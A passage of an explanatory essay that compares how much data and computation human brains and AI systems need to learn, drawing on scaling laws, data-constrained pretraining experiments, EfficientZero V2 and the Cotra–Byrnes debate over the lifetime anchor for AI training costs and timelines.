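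For a network with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.0323 and the data term is 0.0316, so the loss is about 1.881. Raising the number of parameters to 150 trillion cuts the parameter term to 0.0057. The data term can then rise by the same amount, to 0.0582, without changing the loss. That is 1.84 times its old value. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.3658, where D is the number of tokens, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of 1.84^(1/0.3658), or about 5.3.

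| Parameters | Parameter term | Tokens needed for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.0323 | 15 trillion | none |
| 15 trillion | 0.0126 | 4.0 trillion | 3.8 times |
| 150 trillion | 0.0057 | 2.8 trillion | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 trillion | 6.9 times |

Synapses aren't parameters, but the number of parameters a synapse is worth has a modest effect on the data saving. If a synapse is worth a tenth of a parameter, the saving is 3.8-fold. If it is worth a thousand parameters, the saving is still below 6.9-fold, which is the most that removing the whole parameter term could save.

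Enlarging the network to the size of a brain would reduce the text it needs from about 150,000 times what a child hears to about 28,000 times, and a network of unlimited size would still need about 22,000 times as much. According to the formula, even a network of unlimited size would have a loss of about 4.3 after training on 100 million tokens.

The saving depends on the size of the starting network. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, whereas Hoffmann's networks used all of theirs. If only those 32 billion count, the starting network is much too small for its data, and a brain-sized network would need 51 times less data, while one of unlimited size would need 57 times less. The right figure for Kimi K2 is probably between the two calculations. For size alone to save a factor of 150,000, the starting network could have only about 4 million parameters.

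Knoche thinks size matters most for self-driving cars, because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit parameters. Nobody has shown that driving follows the formula for text, but if it did, a brain-sized network might need about 50 times less data here too. By Knoche's figures, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, while a learner who practises for thirty hours at 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Size might explain part of that gap, but far from all of it.

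### How far to trust the formula

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Hoffmann's group trained networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A network with 150 trillion parameters is over 9,000 times as big as the largest of them. The constants are also uncertain. Hoffmann's original, unrounded values give savings of 3.2 and 3.9 times, compared with 5.3 and 6.9 times for the new values.

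The formula also did badly on the only runs that resembled a brain in having few training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high, up to 70 percent above those of networks that used similar computation. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and a network with 150 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens would have about 0.02. They don't know why those runs went wrong, but if the same thing happened to a brain-sized network, it would save less data than the table shows.

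Another problem is that the formula adds the two terms, which implies that halving the data raises a big network's loss by exactly as much as a small one's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on networks with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 million to 400 million tokens of text that they could read repeatedly. With less text, loss rose more in the bigger networks. *Skaling* (2026) also found that a formula linking the two terms mostly made better predictions for runs outside the fitted range. This again suggests that the simpler formula exaggerates how much data a very large network could do without, at least when data is scarce.

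The gap itself may be smaller than the calculation suggests. The calculation estimates how much text a bigger network would need to match Kimi K2's loss, but no child matches that loss. Knoche points out that even language models from 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. People have other abilities that the models lack, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to speaking and understanding like a twelve-year-old. If that loss is much higher than 1.88, a network could reach it with far less than 15 trillion tokens, as the grammar scores in the BabyLM Challenge suggest.

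### Learning from imagined play

Game-playing programs show how much extra processing can do. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a program separately on each of 26 Atari games, starting from random weights each time. The program made 100,000 decisions per game, and each action was repeated for four frames, which amounted to about two hours of play.

The program learns a model of the game along with how to play it. One part of the network turns the screen into a compact description, and another predicts the next description and the reward that would follow from a given action. A third part picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points are still to come.

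Before each move, the program chooses at most eight possible actions and uses its model to predict what would happen after each. It simulates 16 steps in all, dropping the weaker actions as it goes. The network then trains on the result so that next time it suggests the better action immediately.

The program also re-evaluates old positions. Suppose it once reached a good position and then lost because it was still playing badly. The record of that game makes the position look worthless. Later the program can simulate how it would play on from there with its current skill, and give the position a higher value. Simulated results are unreliable while the model is poor, so for the first 40,000 training steps the program uses the rewards it actually received. After that, it still uses them for its most recent experience.

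Wang and colleagues report scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. They give the program's mean as 2.428 and its median as 1.286, though recalculating from the individual game scores they list gives 2.68 and 1.23. The mean overstates the program's typical performance because five games supply about two-thirds of the total. The program beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on 11.

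| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

Knoche notes that the program's best games mostly reward quick reactions and give points often. Its worst games require long searches or patience before any reward. Planning can't help if the program has never found a reward to plan for. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero, although several older programs scored over 20 with the same amount of play. The human players also brought prior knowledge to every game.

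### Should imagined games count?

Byrnes thinks programs like this are somewhat beside the point when comparing people with machines. His example is AlphaZero, which by his figure played 40 million games against itself. If it turned out to need only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

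He also argues that people can't add imagined experience without missing some new data, because someone replaying yesterday's conversation is mostly not paying attention to what is in front of them.

After each real step, EfficientZero V2 trains on 256 stored positions, so it reuses each real step about 256 times on average. If it runs one new search of 16 imagined steps each time, it generates about 410 million imagined steps for 100,000 real ones. At the game's normal speed, these would take about 7,600 hours, or more than ten months without a break. Many of them repeat or overlap, so they aren't equivalent to ten months of varied play.

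Whether to count the imagined steps as data depends on the question. For sample efficiency, they should count as computation, because they contain no information about the game that the program didn't get from its two hours of real play. This way of counting is also useful to an engineer whose robot breaks something every time it makes a mistake.

But Byrnes is right that the two-hour figure alone is weak evidence of whether the program learns like a person. A brain that spent eight hours of sleep replaying the day's events at twenty times their original speed would get 160 hours of replay after 16 waking hours, or ten imagined hours for each real one. EfficientZero V2 gets about 4,000 imagined hours for each real one. A commenter under Knoche's post wondered whether people might run much faster simulations unconsciously, and Byrnes answered that he didn't find this plausible. If he is right,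 people must get their results with far less rehearsal than the program does, so prior knowledge or a better algorithm must explain more of those results.

The comparisons between programs are easier to interpret. MuZero, its successor EfficientZero, and EfficientZero version 2 all learn a model of the game, use it to simulate what might happen, and revisit old positions. After the same amount of play, MuZero had a mean score of 0.562, EfficientZero scored 1.945, and version 2 scored 2.428. When Wang and colleagues changed only how version 2 estimated the value of positions, using a more standard method, its score in Asterix fell from 61,810 to 26,023.

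### Getting more from the same text

Language models can also make several passes through the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, after which the gains quickly faded. With too many passes, the network starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises again, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains.

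In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a network could do with limited text if computation were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a child gets. With the usual training recipe, bigger networks were better at memorising, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes over the text.

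The remedy was mostly to strengthen *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change and 8 to 16 passes over the text, bigger networks once again did better than smaller ones. The network with 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss that the usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to reach.

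This experiment also bears on whether the brain's size explains its efficiency. With N in billions of parameters, the loss followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters, the last term is only about 0.035. An infinitely large network would cut the data needed by a factor of 2.29, compared with 2.09 at this size, so the extra size is worth only about a tenth more text. The formula is based on four network sizes, and extending it to infinity is risky. But it is based on an amount of text much closer to a child's than Hoffmann's formula was, and it suggests that making a single network enormous helps very little when it is trained on so little text.

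Extra parameters helped more when Kim and colleagues divided them among separate networks. They trained an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and whose predictions are averaged. Three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns a different part of the useful patterns in the text. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The estimated limit, with unlimited networks of unlimited size, was a factor of 5.17.

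A learner may need a lot of computation while it learns, but the finished model doesn't have to be big. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained one small network on a mixture of that text and the original. The small network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. When a single network generated the new text instead, a fresh network of the same size could still be trained to outperform it.

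Kim and colleagues made their largest data saving in mathematics. They continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight such models gave a score of 40.6 percent on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. Part of it came from replacing settings that engineers had chosen for plentiful data. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text were enough to raise a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

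### A contest for scarce data

A public contest called Slowrun gives entrants the same 100 million tokens of web text and puts almost no limit on computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), some of whom created the contest, describe an entry with 1.8 billion parameters. Their comparison method trained eight separate networks for 32 passes each and, by their estimate, needed about a tenth as much data as a simple public recipe.

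Training every network from scratch is wasteful, so the q0 method takes many snapshots of the same few networks. It repeatedly raises the step size to push a network away from its current solution, lowers the step size again so that the network settles into another one, and saves a copy. Each later snapshot also learns from the predictions of the one before. If the next word is "cat", the earlier snapshot may also have given some probability to "dog" and almost none to "although", so the new snapshot can learn something about which words are alike. Finally, the method uses a small extra set of text to choose each snapshot's weight.

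| Source | Recipe | Different tokens | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One network, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Five networks averaged | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Xu and colleagues | Hiding random words, added to strong weight decay | 200–400 million | 1.3 times |
| Mandal and colleagues | Eight networks averaged, 256 passes in total | 100 million | About 10 times |
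| Mandal and colleagues | q0, 256 passes in total | 100 million | About 12 times |
| Mandal and colleagues | q0, 960 passes in total | 100 million | About 12.9 times |

The savings reported by Kim's group and Mandal's group aren't directly comparable, because Kim's baseline already used repeated passes and carefully chosen settings, and the same method looks better against a weaker baseline. Both groups' figures are also based on loss. On three multiple-choice tests, the longest q0 run cut the data needed by a factor of about 16 on average, but it scored only 49 percent on one of them, a set of easy school science questions. These models are small, and the savings might differ in large ones. Kim's group expects its savings to persist with more text, but tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

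The returns from additional computation diminished steadily. Going from 256 to 960 passes used almost four times the computation but raised the data saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times. For a network of this size, one pass through 12.9 times as much text would take about 13 times the computation of a single pass through the original text, while q0 took at least 960 times. So computation can replace data, but at this point it takes over 70 times as much computation as a single pass through the larger text would.

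Multiplying the most generous estimate of the saving from size (57 times) by the best figure for training on scarce text (12.9 times) gives a combined saving of about 735 times. This certainly counts some of the benefit twice, because the q0 network was already very large for its data. But even a 735-fold saving would still leave a gap of about 200-fold, down from the original 150,000-fold. On this evidence, size and extra processing could explain a good part of the gap in words, with the rest coming from some mixture of the starting state, the senses, an easier target and a better algorithm, which the experiments can't separate.

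Extra computation can need a better algorithm to be useful. Mandal and colleagues needed a new procedure to benefit from 960 passes, because running an ordinary recipe for that long would have made the network worse. The brain may likewise need a good algorithm to benefit from its size.

### What counts as a similar algorithm

Nearly all the language models in this section, like their baselines, can be described as transformers that learn by gradient descent. But with the same text, their data needs differed by factors of 2 to 13. Anyone who claims that similar algorithms need similar amounts of data therefore has to specify details such as how strongly training discourages memorising, how often the learner goes over old data and whether it combines several versions of itself.

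A single setting can even hide which algorithm is better. Most language models predict the next token, but diffusion models learn by filling in words hidden at random. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better on scarce text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with networks of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, then gave both kinds much stronger weight decay:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
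|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

These are losses, so lower is better. The method gives only an upper limit on the loss for diffusion models, so the small difference in the right-hand column doesn't show that they are worse. Changing one number in the ordinary recipe mattered more than switching to a different kind of model. One wrong number could lead engineers to reject a good copy of the brain's algorithm, just as one setting made tiny batches look unworkable.

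*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size also makes a meaningful difference to how much a network can learn from repeated text, though it tested only networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The best settings also depend on one another. In Kim's experiments, a network that was going to be part of a large ensemble did best with more passes over the data and less weight decay than one working alone. An engineer who accurately copies one part of a learner therefore can't always assume that it will work as well when the other parts are different.

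Forecasters may not need this much precision. A copy of the brain's algorithm ten times less sample-efficient than a person would need about a billion words, still 15,000 times less than Kimi K2's training text. The loose claim could be useful if it meant only that a reasonable copy would come within a factor of ten or so of a person's sample efficiency. But these variations all come from recipes that engineers already had working, and a mistake in an unfamiliar algorithm could increase the data needed by far more, as the learner with one weight showed.

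## What each view implies for the cost of training

Cotra's lifetime anchor rests on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computation would match a human brain. His middle figure was roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a simulated childhood and youth would take

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

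According to Byrnes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra put the price of that much computation at about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied it by the inefficiency factor, which allows for engineers doing worse than biology. She used a range centred on 1,000 for this factor. Byrnes thinks it should be far below 1, and the table uses 0.01 as an example of what he might mean.

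| Inefficiency factor | Training computation | Cost at 2019 prices | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10²² FLOP | $100,000 | A tenth of AlphaStar's training |
| 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million | Ten times AlphaStar's |
| 1,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | $10 billion | Fifty times that of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI trained in 2022 |

A university department could find the money for the first row, but only a few companies could pay for the last.

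Carlsmith's own range is nearly as wide. He estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, and that a chip needs 1 to 100 FLOP to match each one. That puts the lifetime cost between $100,000 and $1 billion before anyone applies a factor. People who think learning depends on the physical details of neurons should favour the upper end or a higher figure. If learning depends on individual molecules, as Cao's argument allows, training would be unaffordable.

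### Cotra's reasons and Byrnes's replies

Cotra used several anchors, each based on a different comparison with biology. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she gave a 10 percent probability to all of them being far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent.

One of her reasons was that deep networks already used far more data than a lifetime holds. She could imagine the anchor being right only if a network much smaller than she expected, doing perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per second of experience, could learn from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. She doubted both conditions, because a network that small would need a much more efficient design than the brain's, and many important abilities, such as long-term planning, seemed to her to need slower feedback.

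Byrnes answered that these are facts about deep networks, and he saw no reason to expect them to hold for the brain's algorithm.

Cotra also argued that if the anchor were right, someone would probably have built such a system already. Even with a factor of 1,000, her range included a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough, and several companies could have paid that. Byrnes replied that companies can't build the system until someone discovers the algorithm, however much they spend. That explains why the system doesn't exist, but it also makes the anchor much less useful for forecasting. Cotra's method estimates a date from when companies will be able to afford the computation, so it can't predict when the system will arrive if they are waiting for a discovery.

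Cotra's other argument compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. In a brief investigation, the researcher Paul Christiano had found that human products tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as natural ones, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought training a system was more like making a product than running one, which suggested a large factor.

Byrnes pointed out that if the chip and the brain are equally sample-efficient, the ratio between their total training computation is the same as the ratio between their rates. Training computation is the computation per second of experience multiplied by the number of seconds, and both would need the same number of seconds. The two ranges would then be estimates of the same number, and they meet at 1,000.

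But he rejected both ranges, because he thought they counted inefficiency twice. Suppose a chip does 5 billion FLOP for each joule of energy. Matching the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second then takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would be a mistake to multiply by another 1,000 because human products are generally less efficient than natural ones, since the 200 kilowatts already reflects how inefficient the chip is. In the same way, Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into operations on a chip. (A commenter objected that a recent AI chip does about a thousand times more low-precision operations per joule. Byrnes agreed that this was closer to what people should expect. The simulation would then need only 200 watts, but the reasoning is the same.)

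This is a good objection to counting the move from tissue to silicon twice. But the factor can also allow for engineers having a worse algorithm than the brain's that wastes data or operations. Carlsmith's figure doesn't include that waste, because he estimated the computation needed to do what the brain does. Byrnes excludes it by assuming that engineers have found the brain's algorithm.

He expects a factor below 1 because a program written for a chip doesn't have to imitate neurons. He limits this to programs that engineers have spent a few years improving, and excludes the "very earliest thrown-together implementations". Cotra was forecasting when transformative AI would first become affordable, so both could be right if the first working version has a factor of 1,000 and a mature one has a factor of 0.01.

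### What equal sample efficiency leaves open

If brains and silicon were equally sample-efficient, forecasters would know how much data a brain-like system needs. To estimate the cost of training, they would also need to know how much computation the system does on each piece of data. Kimi K2 is an example of how much this matters. Engineers estimate a language model's training computation as 6 FLOP for each parameter it uses on each token. For the child, the table assumes Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for twelve years.

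| | Child to age twelve | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 100 million | 15.5 trillion |
| FLOP per word or token | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Total FLOP | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 processed 155,000 times as much text as the child but did only about eight times as much computation, because it did about 1/20,000 as much per token. The comparison is rough, since much of the child's brain was used for seeing and moving, but a very large difference in data can still come with a much smaller difference in computation.

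Programs with the same sample efficiency can have very different training costs. Suppose a new program learned from 100 million words, as a child does. At 2019 prices, its training would cost about $1,000 if it used 10¹² FLOP per word and $1 billion if it used 10¹⁸.

Training time can be estimated from AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained with about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, and the system would get about 80 seconds of experience every second. This estimate assumes that engineers can divide the brain's algorithm among hundreds of chips as easily as AlphaStar's. Byrnes worried that the chips would spend too long exchanging signals. But most connections in a brain are short, so he estimated that if each chip simulated one small block of brain, the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than a standard comparison of brains with supercomputers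 implies.

Some experience, such as handling real objects and talking to people, can't be sped up. A system that needed 30,000 hours of it would spend over three years on that alone, even without a break. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely to be necessary. He would instead use videos, books and virtual worlds, which can be sped up.

The total cost also depends on how many training runs engineers need. In 2021 Byrnes expected one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller experiments to find good settings. In an earlier comment on Cotra's report, he had guessed 10 to 100 runs. With a factor of 1, a hundred runs would cost $1 billion.

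Byrnes estimated how long development would take after the algorithm was discovered, not when it would be discovered. Deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2. He guessed that engineers could develop a brain-like algorithm in three to six years, because they could reuse much of the existing equipment and expertise. He thought there was a more than 25 percent chance that industrial training would begin less than ten years after someone understood the algorithm.

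### One gaming chip

By 2025 Byrnes expected training to take much less computation. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough, he estimated that training would take a thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or an inefficiency factor of 0.02.

He had explained most of his reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mainly about running a finished artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. He started with Carlsmith's estimate of how many signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, but thought the top of the range was too high, and he assumed one FLOP per signal. That gave at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card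 can do. He also thought a program written for the chip might need about a hundred times less, though he didn't justify that number.

His estimate of memory is more surprising. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The card can read that much data a hundred times a second.

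In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a commenter reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If the true figure is near the new limit, the knowledge wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes Byrnes had assumed for the machine. Cannell estimates the brain's capacity to be far higher, at 10¹⁵ bits, and he told Byrnes that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Another objection, in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that synaptic activity is very sparse. A GPU reaches its top speed on dense blocks of numbers, so it might do far fewer useful operations per second on a brain-like network. Byrnes stood by his headline guess of a 75 percent chance that one 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level system at human speed.

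Byrnes estimated the compute needed for training from the compute needed for running by comparing a person's upbringing with their work. Raising someone to age twenty takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of that person's work. Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively about AI forecasts, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes had no great explanation for the difference except that the brain and AI use different algorithms. If the ratio for a brain-like system is twenty, a chip that can run the system can also train it.

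Training on one card might take a long time, though, because a card that runs a mind at human speed also trains it at human speed. At 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, even the 2025 estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take over seven years. Byrnes wrote in a footnote that one card might need "many months", which implies either several times less computation or the faster, lower-precision arithmetic that these cards also offer. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips. At full speed, ten of them would do that much computation in about three weeks, close to his guess of a couple of weeks for training.

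If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, and governments couldn't control it by watching large data centres. But his estimate depends mostly on his opinions about what the brain computes. It also requires equal sample efficiency, since needing a thousand lifetimes of experience would wipe out the savings, but the other numbers in the estimate don't follow from equal sample efficiency.

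A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions of a new method to be much less efficient than later ones. To match top experts, they might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. Companies would run them on clusters they already own, perhaps in combination with language models. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming card. Byrnes expects a much shorter gap, because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core and that 100,000 neuroscience papers would help engineers fill in the details.

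### Does saving data save computation?

Knoche (2026), by contrast, thinks most ways of closing the data gap, such as bigger networks and imagined practice, use more computation. He therefore expects training a human-level system to take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU could reasonably provide.

Under the scaling law for language models, a bigger network can need more computation to train even though it needs less data. By the earlier calculation, going from 1 trillion to 150 trillion parameters cuts the text needed from 15 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training computation rises from 9 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a 28-fold increase, because each token takes 150 times as much computation to process while the number of tokens falls only 5.3-fold.

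This result is good evidence about known methods, but weaker evidence about how much computation an undiscovered algorithm would need. If a network of the same size could learn from 100 million words in one pass, the calculation would give 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thirtieth of what Kimi K2 used. Using less data reduces the total computation whenever the amount of data falls by a larger factor than the computation per datum rises. Knoche himself cites an exception, the experiment in which training on simple artificial patterns helped a model learn from text faster.

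Byrnes relies more on his estimate of how much computation the brain does than on sample efficiency, which he says isn't his main reason for expecting cheap training. Knoche's account of the data gap therefore removes one possible reason to believe in a much cheaper algorithm, but it doesn't show that Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation is too low.

### Why people infer different dates

Human-level AI may not be hard to build, even if brains learn very efficiently. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that building such AI is hard, because evolution makes things complicated even when a simple design would do nearly as well. He added that brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for human-level AI. His main example was flight. Birds are intricate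 and efficient, but people built crude aeroplanes soon after they had powerful enough engines.

This makes an inefficiency factor above 1 less discouraging, since a wasteful machine can still work if computation is cheap enough. But Kokotajlo is rebutting an argument that the problem is hard, not showing that it is easy. Engineers could also see that a glider worked before they had a good engine, while nobody has a small version of the brain's algorithm that clearly needs only more computation.

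Yarrow Bouchard takes AI's slow learning as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard defines general intelligence partly as the ability to learn quickly from little data, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard estimates that AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years and generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which means the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. With Knoche's figure of 13,300 years for AlphaStar, the ratio is about 600.

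Bouchard argues that more computation can't make up for this. For many skills, such as psychotherapy and private negotiation, there are few recordings to learn from. Other skills change too quickly for a system that needs thousands of examples. Bouchard also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Scaling it up again by as much as companies already had would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. That is a serious objection to scaling up the same method, but better algorithms could reduce the electricity needed.

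In 2025 Byrnes expected the next kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years" and doubted it would take less than five, so his forecast for the next few years is closer to Bouchard's than their tone suggests. They differ more about what happens after a discovery. Byrnes thinks an unimpressive system might become superhuman within two years.

The data gap alone is also not enough to justify a very low probability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), also by Bouchard, lists data efficiency as one of six problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard concedes that it is hard to predict when researchers will solve them. Suppose each problem has a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of being solved within seven years. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07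 percent, close to Bouchard's estimate. If one discovery would solve them all, the chance is 30 percent. Byrnes's idea of a simple core of intelligence is much closer to the second case.

### The anchor in late 2026

The highly capable models that companies have trained since Cotra's report are deep networks. Byrnes had excluded deep networks from his argument, so it didn't imply that these models would match the brain's sample efficiency. Cotra expected capable systems to need much more data than a person does, and so far they have.

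Her dates have been less accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve steadily as computation grew, but considers her central forecast, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. The essay relies on John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version of her model. She and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines computation with improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 230.

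Most of the error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3-fold a year, and warned that she had done little research on this. The measured rate for leading models was about threefold a year. With the corrected numbers, her model predicts transformative AI in about 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, but that is weak confirmation because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends.

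The check doesn't show that the lifetime anchor deserved more weight. The essay finds that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network, with tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the forecast. But one of Cotra's reasons for dismissing the lifetime anchor looks weaker now. At her 2019 price, GPT-4's training computation would have cost about $200 million, well within what she thought companies could already afford. Yet nobody had trained anything like it, so the lack of a system in 2019 was poor evidence that the money couldn't have bought one.

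The essay estimates that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, not counting better algorithms. If the largest training runs had grown at that rate after GPT-4, they would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, the centre of the lifetime anchor, around 2025. Someone who thinks today's models are nearly transformative could therefore say that a factor of 1,000 was about right. But that factor would apply to deep networks trained on enormous amounts of text, so it doesn't test Byrnes's much lower factor, which is for an algorithm nobody has found.

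AI might also become transformative while it still learns less efficiently than people. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems could match human AI researchers by working faster and in many copies. A handicap that made every step take 50 percent longer would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Such systems might discover a brain-like algorithm themselves. Forethought expects them to have more trouble with new techniques, though, because they learned about transformers from a huge amount of human writing, and a newly discovered algorithm would have no textbooks.
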